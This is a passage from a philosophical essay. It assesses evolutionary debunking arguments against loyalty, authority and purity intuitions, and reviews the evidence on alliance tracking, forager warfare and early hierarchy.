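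The egoist has the same problem. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter point out that animals that care more about themselves tend to leave more offspring, so we would feel we had a special reason to care about our own pain and death whether or not we had one.

Singer believes that reason can take us from concern for our own group to concern for everyone. Kahane compares this to advising a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his yard isn't special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, it is pointless everywhere. Similarly, if evolution discredits our concern for the people close to us, extending that concern to everyone can't justify it.

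The comparison is a little unfair to Greene. If a customs officer searches only lorries with foreign drivers, and does so out of prejudice, we have a reason to object to his choice of lorries but not to searching lorries. Similarly, we might find that mere distance explains whom we help, and this would be no objection to helping. But Kahane argues that evolution also explains why we help at all. Greene therefore needs a reason to trust our concern for others more than the limits on it, and evolution doesn't supply one.

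Other critics of Singer make similar arguments. According to Cosker-Rowland, Katia Vavova thinks that if altruism towards relatives is suspect, so is the impartial altruism that people reach by reasoning from it. Folke Tersman argues that we can find a possible debunking explanation for almost any moral judgement. Impartial intuitions may be a product of Christianity, for instance, or philosophers may hold them because they care too much about having a simple theory. Singer suggests that people object to euthanasia partly because they grew up in a society shaped by Christianity, but Kahane notes that Nietzsche would have regarded Singer's utilitarianism as a leftover of Christianity too.

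### Whether we know that pain is bad

De Lazari-Radek and Singer thought that universal benevolence escaped these difficulties, because evolution would not have led people to care equally about everyone's good. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane grants this for the sake of argument, but argues that a principle requiring us to give equal weight to everyone's good leaves open what is good for people. Utilitarians normally add that pleasure is good and pain is bad. These beliefs are among the easiest to explain by evolution since, as Sharon Street points out, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants.

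De Lazari-Radek and Singer face a dilemma. If an evolutionary origin discredits our partiality to friends and family, it also discredits our belief that pain is bad. If the belief about pain can be defended, partialists can probably use the same defence. Natural selection must also have favoured partiality and beliefs about well-being together, because favouring my own children helps them survive only if I have some idea of what is good for them.

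Kahane thinks that some ideas about well-being might survive the argument, such as the view that the good life consists of ascetic contemplation or celibate union with God. But a utilitarian who tried to maximise ascetic contemplation and did nothing to relieve pain would have little in common with Singer.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied that if every theory of well-being has a debunking explanation, none of them has an advantage, and we can go back to comparing them on other grounds. Kahane imagines members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they believe in his greatness only because somebody brainwashed them, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than resume the argument.

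A different response is that reason can confirm what evolution led us to believe. If reason can reach truths that never helped anyone survive, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer hold, we might reflect on pain and see that it really is bad. But many people say they have reflected on their duties to their families and found those equally convincing. If Singer tells them that their conviction comes only from evolution, they can say the same to him about pain. He could instead find a flaw in their reasoning, but then he wouldn't need the evolutionary argument.

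A defender of the belief that pain is bad can also start by assuming that it is true. If evolution gave us this belief because it kept us away from injuries, then evolution gave us a true belief without tracking the truth about value. Philosophers call this a *third-factor* explanation. It may look circular, but we can't show that our eyesight is reliable without relying on our senses at some point either. The difficulty is that a patriot can make the same move, by assuming that loyalty is good and adding that evolution encouraged it because loyal groups survived. We may be much more certain about pain than he is about loyalty. That is a good reason to treat the two beliefs differently, but it doesn't depend on their origins.

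Perhaps we don't need to rely on intuition about pain, because we can feel how bad it is. Kahane answers that we may know what pain feels like without perceiving an objective fact that it is bad, and that evolution could still explain why we move from the feeling to the belief. The appeal to feeling still deserves some weight. If the badness of pain lies in how it feels, then the feeling both helps to explain the belief and makes it true. Nothing similar seems to hold for the diplomat, since nobody can discover that treason is wrong by attending to a sensation. But the appeal to feeling would show only that my pain is bad for me, and I would need some further reason to care about yours.

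Utilitarians could also hold that it is objectively true that everyone's good matters equally, but that what is good for a person depends on what she wants. On this view, pain is bad for her because she wants it to stop, and it doesn't matter that evolution gave her this desire. This distinction between morality and well-being has some independent support. It would be odd to call something good for a woman if it wouldn't appeal to her at all, however well she understood it, but we can decide that a murderer did wrong without asking what he wants.

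This seems to be the best answer to Kahane's dilemma, but critics of binding intuitions may not welcome one consequence. Many people want to belong to a nation, to live under respected elders or to keep their sacred places undefiled. If a person's good depends on what she wants, these things are part of the good of people who want them, and a utilitarian has to count them. Loyalty, authority and purity would then matter because people have an interest in them, even if intuitions about them were no evidence of our duties.

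### Street and Joyce on morality as a whole

Some philosophers accept that evolution threatens every moral belief. Richard Joyce observes that we can explain how the moral sense evolved without assuming that anything was really right or wrong in the ancestral environment. Natural selection would have given people the same moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true, so he concludes that we have no grounds for holding them. Darwin had already remarked that if humans had evolved under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

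Street gives philosophers who believe in objective values a choice. They can claim that natural selection favoured people who recognized these values, but she considers this poor science. Or they can admit that natural selection pushed our judgements in directions unrelated to the truth, but then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if many of those judgements were correct.

Kahane shows that people can accept most of this reasoning and still reach different conclusions, depending on what they think moral claims mean.

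| Position | What follows | Whether to go on making moral judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Joyce: moral claims are about objective facts, but our practical reasons can depend on what we want | No moral belief is justified | Yes, as a useful fiction |
| Street: it is implausible that we know nothing about value | Value depends on our attitudes and is not objective | Yes, much as before |
| Every claim about value or reasons is about objective facts | No such claim is justified | We couldn't justifiably believe that we had reason to do anything |

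None of these positions helps someone who wants to debunk loyalty and keep care. If Joyce is right, evolution undermines both, and if Street is right, it undermines neither. On Street's view, impartial benevolence might even be harder to justify than loyalty, because most people's attitudes are partial and it is hard to see how a strictly impartial principle could follow from them. Kahane suspects that many people, perhaps including Singer, would sooner give up objective values than the belief that suffering is bad.

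The selective debunker therefore needs the global argument to fail. That argument's weak point is Street's claim that evolution has thoroughly "saturated" our judgements about value. Kahane notes that these judgements vary a great deal between and within cultures, which natural selection can't easily explain. If evolution strongly influenced only some of them, and we can tell roughly which, we have a reason to trust those less, but not to distrust the others.

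Cofnas doubts the evolutionary explanations themselves. Male lions kill the cubs of their partner's previous mate, and Street thinks that if we had evolved like lions, we would judge the killing of children differently. Cofnas replies that men might then have wanted to kill their stepchildren, but the children, their mothers and their biological fathers would have objected. Much of morality consists of telling people not to act on their natural impulses. He also points out that favouring our own relatives, as natural selection might lead each of us to do, is not the same as believing that everyone should favour theirs.

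These doubts help defend morality as a whole, but they don't help the selective debunker much, because they apply equally to her explanation of loyalty. For example, an evolved disposition to stand by my group is not the same as a belief that the rival's diplomat ought to stand by hers. Cofnas thinks that every evolutionary explanation of a moral belief is only a "how-possibly" explanation, which describes how the belief could have arisen if certain unverified conditions had held. He quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who notes that scientists can't agree on whether morality has one foundation, three, five or six, or whether people are born with it or learn it.

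If how-possibly explanations can't discredit a belief, Singer's argument against partiality fails along with Street's. If they can, an opponent only has to find one for universal benevolence, and Cofnas proposes one that explains why the belief arose in a particular intellectual community. Cofnas thinks how-possibly explanations can discredit beliefs. Scientists can't yet say exactly what causes the visions of an afterlife that some people have when they nearly die, but hallucination is a plausible explanation, so we needn't suppose that the visions reveal another world. He thinks we should likewise prefer an explanation of moral beliefs that does without objective moral facts of a special, non-natural kind. The philosopher William FitzPatrick objects that simplicity favours this explanation only if the world lacks such facts, which is what the two sides disagree about. Whoever is right,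 Cofnas's argument is against one theory of what moral truth is, and it gives us no reason to trust care more than loyalty.

### A more careful principle

Cosker-Rowland thinks critics of selective debunking have misunderstood what it requires. A belief can be justified even if we would have held it had it been false, though people often assume otherwise. Suppose jurors convict a man based on eyewitnesses, fingerprints and DNA. They would also have convicted him if he had been innocent and conspirators had planted all the evidence, but their belief in his guilt is justified because they have no reason to suspect a conspiracy.

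So Cosker-Rowland proposes two conditions for debunking a belief. We must have good reason to think that a certain cause produced it, and we should expect that cause to have produced it even if it were false. Suppose that Blake watches a video and then reads some data that convince her that virtual reality helps people with anxiety. The experimenters later tell her that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues that led them to interpret the data this way, and that they can't say whether she was one of them. Her belief is no longer justified. If only one participant in a thousand had seen the cues, she could reasonably keep it.

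The reason for distrusting a belief's cause also has to be independent of the disputed belief. An opponent of vaccines may tell a doctor that she trusts vaccines only because she went to medical school. This gives her no reason for doubt, since he distrusts medical schools only because he thinks they are wrong about vaccines. Similarly, someone whose only objection to a patriotic upbringing is that it produces patriots hasn't shown that it leads people into error.

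This principle answers Tersman, because a merely possible debunking explanation is no more worrying than a merely possible conspiracy. It may also answer Regina Rini's argument that debunking leads to an infinite regress. A debunker who says that some process is insensitive to moral truth relies on a moral judgement, for example that distance doesn't matter morally. Rini argues that a debunker who has found some of her moral judgements unreliable should ask whether this one is reliable. She needs to show that it came from a trustworthy process, then that her belief in that process did too, and so on without end. Cosker-Rowland replies that the debunker needs only to have no good reason to distrust the judgement. Someone who learns that she misjudges colours should check her hearing, but if she finds nothing wrong with it, she needn't prove that it is perfect.

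Relying on some moral judgements to assess others seems right in general, since otherwise nobody could correct any of their faculties. But in this debate, the judgement that group membership doesn't matter probably comes from care and fairness, and if loyalty's evolutionary history is a reason for suspicion, so is theirs. So the debunker has to find a relevant difference between the two histories.

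De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim that evolution would not lead us to care about strangers for their own sake, and their critics mostly don't contest this. Cosker-Rowland argues that, if we grant the claim, no evolutionary explanation undermines our beliefs about what we owe to strangers.

| Belief | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| We have a reason not to assault strangers, apart from any further consequences | It survives |
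| We have a reason to save strangers' lives when we can easily do so | It survives |
| We have a reason to favour our own children simply because they are ours | Its justification goes |
| We have a reason to keep promises even if no good comes of it | Its justification goes |
| We have a reason to punish wrongdoers for its own sake | Its justification goes |

So a selective argument doesn't have to discredit all of morality, which is what Kahane and Vavova feared. It would discredit devotion to one's country simply because it is one's own, along with favouring one's children. But it also discredits part of fairness, and it leaves us more certain of what we owe a stranger than of what we owe a son or daughter. Few people who distrust loyalty will be happy with that. They could still justify parents' special care for their children, as Singer does, on the grounds that children need someone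 in particular to look after them.

The results depend on the assumption about strangers, which Cosker-Rowland doesn't claim to know is true. Natural selection often produces crude tendencies. Ancestors who hardly ever met strangers might have evolved a general reluctance to hurt people, because that was a simple way to protect their relatives and companions. If so, evolution also explains our reluctance to assault strangers, and the first two beliefs in the table are no safer than the rest.

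The test would also protect some binding intuitions. If evolution would not make us care about strangers for their own sake, it is hard to see why it would make us respect their shrines or their loyalty to their own countries. A critic can say that binding intuitions that favour our own side are the most likely to fail, but she can't reject them all.

Cosker-Rowland also shows that one theory of reasons, *internalism*, can escape debunking. It holds that people have a reason to do something only if it serves a desire or aim they have. The usual arguments for internalism concern what it means to have a reason, and believing them would hardly have helped anyone survive. An internalist can therefore debunk claims that people have duties of loyalty that serve none of their aims. But a patriot who loves her country still has a reason to serve it.

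### The debunker's dilemma

Kumar and May think that arguments against large groups of moral beliefs tend to fail for a more general reason. A critic has to show both that the beliefs are mainly based on some process and that the process is defective, but can usually show only one of these. They call this the *debunker's dilemma*.

Some influences are clearly defective but too weak to discredit moral judgement in general. For example, people may judge a moral dilemma differently depending on the order in which they hear several cases. The order is obviously irrelevant, but a review of the experiments that found such effects concluded that about 80 per cent of judgements didn't change. Passing feelings of disgust also seem to be a defective but weak influence.

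People condemn a thief because he hurt someone or took more than his share, and these are good reasons even if evolution first led people to notice them. It would be foolish to believe something merely because the belief helped one's ancestors reproduce, but nobody reasons like this. Kumar and May compare evolution to a mother who punishes her child whenever the child makes her angry. If she gets angry mostly when the child lies, steals or hits people, the child will correctly learn that these acts are wrong, even though her anger may seem to have nothing to do with morality.

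Kumar and May's defence of morality also covers loyalty, which they include among the considerations that are certainly not irrelevant or defective. They point out that if something like the Golden Rule is true, evolution was not entirely disconnected from moral truth, since it led people to cooperate. This is less reassuring about conflicts between groups, because evolved cooperation may well have been limited to members of the same group. Kumar and May also concede that evolution may be a special problem for anyone who thinks moral truth is wholly independent of how people think and feel.

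Defenders of morality rely on a moral assumption, but so do debunkers. Vavova argues that if we set aside all our moral beliefs, for all we know morality could require anything, even staring at the sun all day. We would then have no reason to think that evolution had led us away from the truth. So to show that evolution distorted our intuitions about loyalty, debunkers have to assume something about what is right, and defenders can fairly ask where that assumption came from.

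Kumar and May recommend a narrower kind of argument, which compares two similar cases. Suppose Frank condemns dog fighting but accepts factory farming, and Dana tells him that factory farming is no better. Frank has to find a relevant difference between them or change his mind about one. Experiments can show what leads people to judge the two cases differently. If Frank does so only because he is used to dogs and not to pigs, he should judge them alike.

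This *consistency reasoning* doesn't determine which judgement he should change. In a study that Kumar and May describe, judges granted parole in about 65 per cent of cases just after a meal and in almost none just before one. If hunger explains this, rather than some difference in the cases heard before meals, the judges are either too harsh when hungry or too lenient when full. The study doesn't show which, though many commentators assumed that they were too harsh when hungry.

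The drowning child case works the same way. If only distance explains why we think we must save her but need not save children abroad, then either we must help them all or we need not help any. So Kahane can reverse this argument too, and conclude that we need not save her. Kumar and May answer that when people are surer of one judgement than the other, they should revise the one they are less sure of, and nearly everybody is surer that they must save the drowning child. This answer is reasonable only if the global argument fails, because otherwise evolution might also explain why they are so sure.

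We can use the same method on binding intuitions without making claims about their evolution. Suppose a woman despises a soldier who deserts her country's army and admires one who deserts the enemy's. If she can say that the enemy is fighting an unjust war, that is a relevant difference. If the only difference is whose army it is, she should think the same of both. Similarly, if the only difference between eating an amputated toe and throwing it away is that eating it disgusts her, she should judge the two alike, though she could still decide that both are wrong and that we ought to bury the toe.

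A distinction can seem arbitrary if we describe it incorrectly. Kumar and May's example is someone who supports affirmative action for black people but not for white people. She seems arbitrary if we say she distinguishes them by skin colour, but she may be responding to a history of mistreatment. Similarly, a woman who helps a neighbour before a foreigner may seem to care only about nationality, when in fact the neighbour once looked after her children.

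### Whether mismatch and past error are safer grounds

The objection changes when the critic replaces the argument from origin with Greene's principle about unfamiliar problems. That principle doesn't assume that evolution is indifferent to moral truth, and it can't discredit all of morality, because saying that an intuition misfires in a new setting implies that it worked in another.

The argument from mismatch applies to care and fairness as much as to loyalty. In Greene's own example of the distant children, care fails under modern conditions. Intuitions about fairness can fail too. Kumar and May suggest that our automatic feelings about property may stop us from dealing with great inequalities of wealth, but they think our feelings about autonomy and self-respect correctly show us what is wrong with slavery, whatever its effects on the general good. So the argument casts doubt on intuitions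 about particular problems, rather than on loyalty as a whole. For example, it gives people a reason to distrust their sense of fairness in negotiations about carbon emissions, but not their loyalty to a friend in hospital.

Care and loyalty may still differ in how people can correct them. If a man learns that a distant child suffers just as much as the one in front of him, his own concern for suffering gives him a reason to help her. His loyalty to his country gives him no such reason to consider the foreigners it harms, because they aren't its members. He might be ashamed when his country behaves badly, and then his loyalty would give him some reason to consider them, but only because he wants his country to be just and not only successful. This suggests that care more often gives people a reason to correct its mistakes, though it remains to be shown that they actually do so.

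The argument from track record also doesn't discredit all of morality, because a critic who finds an error always trusts some other moral judgement. But she should examine care and fairness as strictly as loyalty. The feuding herders in Greene's parable all thought they were getting justice, and parents have lied to protect guilty children because they loved them. Nobody seems to have compared the number of such errors with the number that loyalty has caused.

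A fair comparison would be difficult, because if critics call a judgement mistaken whenever it leads to needless suffering or unequal treatment, care and fairness will almost always seem reliable. This is less of a problem where both sides already agree that something was an error, as they usually do about racism. Cofnas would reply that if people converged on liberal values out of self-interest, their agreement is weak evidence. But a debunker arguing with a patriot needs only premises the patriot accepts, and a patriot who condemns racism can't use Cofnas's objection to reject that premise without doubting his own view.

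### What would settle the matter

Some of this depends on philosophical questions that no experiment can answer. One is whether there is a moral truth independent of our attitudes, as the argument from origin assumes. If there is, another is whether people may rely on their strongest convictions to defend their moral beliefs. If they may, so may the defender of loyalty, and the two sides must argue about how strong their convictions are. If they may not, we have to give up the belief that pain is bad along with the belief that the diplomat did wrong, unless well-being depends on what people want.

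Other parts of the dispute are about facts. Evidence that our concern for strangers came from reasoning or learning would support Cosker-Rowland's way of distinguishing between moral beliefs, while evidence that it is a simple by-product of concern for those around us would weaken it. Comparing the errors of care with those of loyalty would be harder, since researchers would first have to agree on a list of cases without using care or loyalty as the only standard.

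Psychologists could most easily test whether particular loyalty intuitions favour one's own side. They could ask each participant to judge two diplomats, one from the participant's own country and one from its rival, who each sell a secret that the buyer already has. A participant who condemns only her own country's diplomat should either name a relevant difference or change one of her verdicts. If she condemns both equally, her intuition is not simply a preference for her own group, and a critic would need another reason to reject it.

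## How good is the evidence that these intuitions evolved for small rival groups?

Asking people about the two diplomats could show whether someone's loyalty favours her own country, but not how she came to have it. Critics who argue from evolution often say that binding intuitions evolved to hold small rival groups together. This requires that natural selection, and not only upbringing, shaped the intuitions. It also requires that our ancestors lived in small groups that were often in conflict, and that the intuitions spread because they helped such groups hold together. Any of these claims could be false while the rest are true. The evidence is better for loyalty than for authority or purity.

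### Sorting people into sides

The best-known experiments on this subject began as research on race. Psychologists had found that people automatically notice a stranger's race, sex and age, and for two decades had failed to find circumstances in which people ignored race. In *Can race be erased?*, Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001) doubted that humans could have evolved to notice race as such. Early foragers travelled on foot and rarely moved camp more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone of another race. But they needed to know who was allied with whom, both among neighbouring bands and within their own. Kurzban and colleagues proposed that people notice race because, where races live apart, it is a clue to who sides with whom.

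To test this, they showed students photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight the season before. Each photograph appeared for 8.5 seconds with a sentence from a heated conversation, such as "you were the ones that started the fight". After 24 sentences and a minute's distraction, the students unexpectedly had to match each sentence to its speaker. Their many mistakes showed how they had sorted the speakers, because a student who remembers only that a speaker was on the yellow team will tend to confuse him with another yellow player. Each team had two black and two white players, so race did not indicate which team a player was on.

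In one version all the players wore the same colour, and students could work out the teams only from what the players said. In another, each team had its own shirt colour. Kurzban and colleagues measured sorting with a number, *r*, that is about 0 when people don't sort in a given way and rises towards 1 as they do so more consistently. The coloured shirts raised sorting by team from 0.31 to 0.79 and lowered sorting by race from 0.67 to 0.49. When the experimenters repeated this with new photographs, sorting by race fell so far that they could no longer detect it reliably. Sorting by sex, which they tested by putting women on the teams, fell much less.

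Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, repeated the race experiment online with 463 people, having published their plan in advance. They found that the shirts reduced sorting by race, but only slightly. They calculated that the data were only 1.82 times as likely if the shirts had reduced this sorting as if they had made no difference, which statisticians regard as very weak evidence. They also mention an earlier attempt, by Johnson and Cesario, that found a similarly small reduction, which could have been due to chance.

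| Experiment | Same shirts | Team shirts |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzban and colleagues, sorting by race | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Kurzban and colleagues, sorting by race, new photographs | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Kurzban and colleagues, sorting by sex | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Voorspoels and colleagues, sorting by race | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Pietraszewski (2021) points out that neither the original experiment nor the repetitions tested whether sorting people by race is a byproduct of tracking alliances. The players belonged to racially mixed teams in both versions, and only the shirts differed. To find out how mixed teams affect sorting by race, experimenters also need a version without teams. Pietraszewski adds that the original method of correcting for chance errors, which Voorspoels and colleagues also used, was faulty, so all the figures in the table may be wrong.

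Pietraszewski ran the missing comparison with 396 students. When the same faces and shirts appeared with quarrelsome sentences that gave no hint of teams, students sorted strongly by race (0.75) and ignored shirt colour. When the sentences and shirts indicated two mixed teams, sorting by race fell to 0.53 with football teams and 0.49 with basketball teams. When the shirts also stayed visible during the memory test, sorting by race disappeared (−0.07). This last version probably exaggerates the effect, since students could match a sentence to a shirt without remembering the speaker, and he thinks the true effect lies between the two results. Sorting by sex began at 0.80 and never fell below 0.62. The original hypothesis has better support now than it had when it became famous.

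These results are fairly good evidence that people keep track of sides and quickly revise their idea of who is on which, but much weaker evidence about the origin of loyalty intuitions. The students made memory errors, and nobody asked them whether it would be wrong for a player to help the other team. Someone can know who plays for whom and think no worse of a player who changes clubs. The students were also about 19 years old on average, and had grown up among school teams, cliques and political parties. People who had learned from ordinary experience that sides matter would probably sort the players in the same way. The comparison with sex rules out the explanation that the students had too little attention to spare for a second category, but it can't show that the ability to track alliances is inborn.

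The experiments also give little support to the claim that the groups were rivals. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) found that people also sort others by race less, and sometimes not at all, when they see peaceful cooperation across racial lines, and concluded that this effect doesn't require a common enemy. If loyalty depends on an ability to track alliances, that ability may respond as readily to people who work together as to people who fight together.

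A debunker who thinks that a patriot would have favoured whichever group was salient can still use these results. Students sorted strangers by shirt colour after less than four minutes, which suggests that people's sense of "us" depends heavily on the cues around them. But the same flexibility makes it harder to argue that loyalty is stuck in the conditions of the past. Someone who works in a mixed hospital or serves in a mixed regiment has plenty of evidence that her colleagues are on her side, and the ability the experiments measure is good at picking up such evidence.

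### How common war was

Researchers disagree about ancestral war largely because they disagree about which foragers resemble our ancestors. Twentieth-century anthropologists seldom saw foragers fight on a large scale. Many described fluid bands with little attachment to any one place, and so little violence, presumably because people who quarrelled could leave. Boyd and Richerson, in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, think these foragers are a poor guide to the past, because more powerful farmers or herders surrounded them and states often tried to suppress their wars. Boyd and Richerson look instead at foragers who lived among other foragers, beyond the control of any state.

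Some of these people fought large battles. William Buckley, who escaped after being transported to Australia in 1803, lived with an Aboriginal group for most of the next 35 years and described an attack on it by 300 men. The anthropologist Ernest Burch collected elders' accounts of 77 raids and battles fought among the Iñupiaq of north-western Alaska in the first half of the nineteenth century. In one, between 350 and 400 men attacked a village of about 600 people, walking barefoot to avoid being heard. The villagers saw them coming and drove them onto a field of sharpened caribou bones. These Iñupiaq did not farm and were sparsely settled, with about 20 square kilometres of land per person.

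Boyd and Richerson admit that their sample was not random. They compare their method to that of fossil hunters, who look where they expect to find fossils. This is a reasonable way to show that foragers could fight on this scale, but not how often they did. Most of their accounts also come from the last three hundred years, whereas our species evolved during the Pleistocene, which ended more than 11,000 years ago. The oldest evidence of large battles that they cite is rock art in northern Australia from over 6,000 years ago, including a scene with 68 figures in two opposing groups. Skeletons show that violence was common among foragers, but they don't reliably show how many people fought on each side.

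Even if war was common, it might not be what made people loyal. Boyd and Richerson collected many examples of peaceful cooperation on the same scale as war.

| Occasion | People who took part |
|---|---|
| Battle between Blackfoot and Shoshone, about 1726 | 350 Blackfoot warriors |
| Caribou drive near the Coppermine River in Canada, 1771 | 350 to 600 |
| Killing of about 200 bison in Colorado, 8,500 years ago | About 150 |
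| Building a salmon weir across the Klamath River in California | Several hundred to cut timber, about 70 to build |
| Eel harvest at the best sites in south-eastern Australia | 800 to 1,000 |

A bison drive, like a battle, needs people who won't leave the work to others. At the cliffs of Head-Smashed-In in Alberta, people coaxed a herd between lines of stone markers several kilometres long and then rushed at it together from behind. Afterwards they had to drag, skin and slice hundreds of animals before the meat spoiled. Anyone could have slipped away from the butchering and still eaten in the winter, so a sense that shirking is shameful would have been as useful here as in war. If loyalty intuitions spread mainly because of such work, "evolved for small rival groups" describes them badly, and the critic can no longer suggest that their function is hostility.

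### Loyalty in groups too large to police

Boyd and Richerson think that cooperation among hundreds of people is hard for evolutionary theory to explain. Suppose five people hunt together for a prize worth 100 to each of them, and each hunter raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. If one stays in camp, each of the others loses 10 on average, so it is worth giving up 5 to punish him. Now suppose 300 people fight for a victory worth 100 to each, and each fighter raises the chance of winning by only a tenth of a percentage point. If one deserts, each of the others loses only 0.1 on average. None of them gains by giving up 5 to punish him, though the others would be better off if one of them did.

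Relatives and regular partners can solve this problem in a small band. Boyd and Richerson argue that in larger groups the solution probably depended on human intelligence, language and culture, which allow people to agree that deserters deserve punishment. If so, genes alone are unlikely to explain why anyone feels bound to several hundred people, and a critic who says "evolution" explains it has to include the evolution of customs. Singer allowed for this when he said patriotism might have spread because cultures that encouraged it outlasted others. But customs change much faster than genes, so we can't assume that a loyalty learned from culture still fits only Pleistocene conditions.

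Boyd and Richerson reject what they call the "mismatch hypothesis", which holds that our ancestors cooperated only in bands of 20 or 30, and that people today cooperate with strangers because their minds still react as if everyone around them were a bandmate. This hypothesis is easy to confuse with Greene's argument that loyalty solves problems within groups and causes them between groups. Evidence that hundreds of foragers worked together to build salmon weirs counts against the mismatch hypothesis, but not against Greene's argument, because a large group can be as hostile to its neighbours as a small one.

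The evidence weakens one version of the mismatch argument, that loyalty to a nation is a misfiring of feelings that evolved for people one knows. Boyd and Richerson report that the peoples in their examples typically numbered between 500 and a few thousand, and that large conflicts were more common between such peoples than within them. The Modoc of California and Oregon, for instance, raided neighbouring peoples but never other Modoc villages. Few people could have known everyone in a group of several thousand, so some foragers were apparently loyal to people they had never met. A nation of 50 million is still 10,000 times larger than a people of 5,000. Perhaps this difference matters, but the critic has to explain why.

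Better evidence of large ancestral wars would also weaken the mismatch argument. If our ancestors regularly assembled hundreds of fighters against other peoples, then a citizen who joins her country's army is using her loyalty much as they used theirs. The main change is in how much war destroys. In the example with tokens, loyal groups did better than disloyal ones when fighting used up few tokens and worse when it used up many. Greene's worry about weapons of mass destruction therefore still applies, because the Iñupiaq could not have destroyed a city. But it supports a warning about modern war, not a general distrust of loyalty in conflicts between groups.

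Some foragers also had much practice at making peace. Boyd and Richerson describe the law of the Yurok, Hupa and Karok, three peoples of northern California who were suspicious of strangers, jealous of the rich and quick to pursue a grievance. Everyone knew that this led to ruinous feuds, so they adopted rules for ending them. Every injury, including an insult, had a price. The injured person shunned the offender until the two agreed on compensation, usually with the help of a mediator who knew the law. Shunning inconvenienced the friends and relatives of both, so other people pressed them to settle. Anyone who showed a grudge after payment committed a new offence.

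Families and communities had no standing in this law. Quarrels belonged to individuals, so a man could not treat an injury to his cousin as an attack on his people. This supports part of Greene's diagnosis, since these peoples kept the peace by stopping group loyalty from turning one person's quarrel into everyone's. But Greene also thinks the wish to settle conflicts on terms everyone could accept is recent, and the Californian rules look like an earlier attempt to do so. Anthropologists learned of the rules from elderly people in the early twentieth century, so nobody can say how old the rules were. If such arrangements were common earlier, conflict between groups is a more familiar problem than Greene supposes, and culture may have shaped some loyalties to deal with it.

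### Leaders before farming

On the usual account, our ancestors lived in mobile bands of a few dozen people until about 12,000 years ago, shared their food and had no rulers. *The economics of early inequality* still reports broad agreement that almost everyone lived in small mobile bands 15,000 years ago. This view rests partly on similarities among living foragers on different continents. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* finds that Agta camps in the Philippines are similar in size and kinship to those of the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza and Ju/'hoansi of Africa. It also notes that these peoples do not represent all past foragers, since they may live on land that farmers didn't want and have long dealt with neighbours who farm.

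This account is awkward for critics who think that intuitions about authority evolved to hold bands together. If nobody was in charge, a feeling that one ought to obey would have had little use. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks that foragers kept equality by joining forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. In such a band, people who resented bullies might have done better than people who respected them. Deference could be older than these bands. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* points out that great apes are very hierarchical and have dispositions for dominance and submission. But in that case, deference evolved because it kept weaker animals out of fights with stronger members of their own group, and it had little to do with rival groups.

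Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reject the usual account and argue that humans have lived in many kinds of societies for at least 120,000 years, including large, settled and unequal ones. Their clearest case is a recent one, the Calusa of Florida. Although the Calusa lived mainly by fishing and gathering, a hereditary ruler governed 50 to 60 villages and collected tribute when Spaniards met them in the sixteenth century. Singh and Glowacki also doubt that today's mobile foragers have always been as equal as they look. In 1928 an observer of the !Kung (also called the Ju/'hoansi) wrote that their leaders had considerable influence. By the 1950s, after neighbouring herders had taken control of much of their land, an anthropologist found leaders who merely expressed what the group had already agreed.

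Singh and Glowacki have less evidence about ancient societies. They list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions and mark 17 of them as unequal, meaning that people differed greatly in wealth, had fixed ranks or obeyed leaders who could coerce them. Only five of the 34 cases reach back into the Pleistocene, the oldest to about 29,000 years ago, and only two of those five count as unequal. For earlier times, they infer that some people in southern Africa probably formed such societies too, because foragers tend to settle and form hierarchies where food is plentiful and reliable, and people there were systematically gathering shellfish by about 160,000 years ago.

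The inference is plausible, but it assumes that early people responded to rich coasts in the same way as recent people did. *Toward an evolutionary ecology of (in)equality* reports that archaeologists seldom find fixed inequality, judged mostly by burial goods and house size, from before about 11,000 years ago, though some of them dispute this. The lack of finds is not conclusive, because sea levels were much lower for most of the last ice age and many coastal settlements from that time must now lie under water. I think Singh and Glowacki have shown that we shouldn't assume our ancestors were all equal, but not that many of them lived under rulers.

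Both accounts allow for the authority of elders. Defenders of the egalitarian model claim equality only among people of similar age and sex, and Singh and Glowacki say that a coalition of older men often held ritual or political authority even in small mobile groups. So there is better evidence for ancient deference to elders than to governments. The son who walked off at the wedding may have violated a very old expectation, but it is not obvious that a citizen who breaks a foolish law has.

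If some of our ancestors had rulers, it also matters what the rulers did. Singh and Glowacki describe several explanations of why rich resources lead to hierarchy. People living close together may need a leader to settle disputes, organize work or direct them in war. Military societies among the Plains Indians, for example, kept order during buffalo hunts, raids and tribal gatherings. Another explanation is that one faction takes control of the best site and makes everyone else pay to use it.

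Suppose a family controls a stretch of river where a worker catches 100 fish, and he could catch 40 elsewhere. The family can take almost 60 of his fish before he does better by leaving. A worker who quarrels with the family may lose his place, so one who feels that its demands are right will probably eat better. His feeling of duty would spread even though the family gives him nothing but access to a river it didn't make. Deference that evolved this way is clearly open to a debunking argument, much more so than deference to someone who stops a hunter from scattering the herd too early, because the hunter and everyone else are better off if he obeys.

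*Farewell to the 'childhood of man'* argues that foragers in the highly seasonal climate of the last ice age deliberately switched between hierarchy and equality. If this is right, a person might have obeyed a leader during large seasonal hunts and treated him as an equal for the rest of the year. People who lived this way would have had little use for a lasting sense that they must obey an authority because it is the authority, which is the feeling Huemer wants to explain. Their reasons for obeying would have been closer to the ordinary ones that survive his criticism, such as coordination, which no longer apply when the task is over.

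### Purity and the enforcement of arbitrary rules

For purity, the claim about small rival groups has even less direct support. Avoiding infection is useful with or without rivals, so a critic also needs something like Kelly's thesis that disgust later came to mark group boundaries. The evidence that disgust protects people from disease does not support that thesis.

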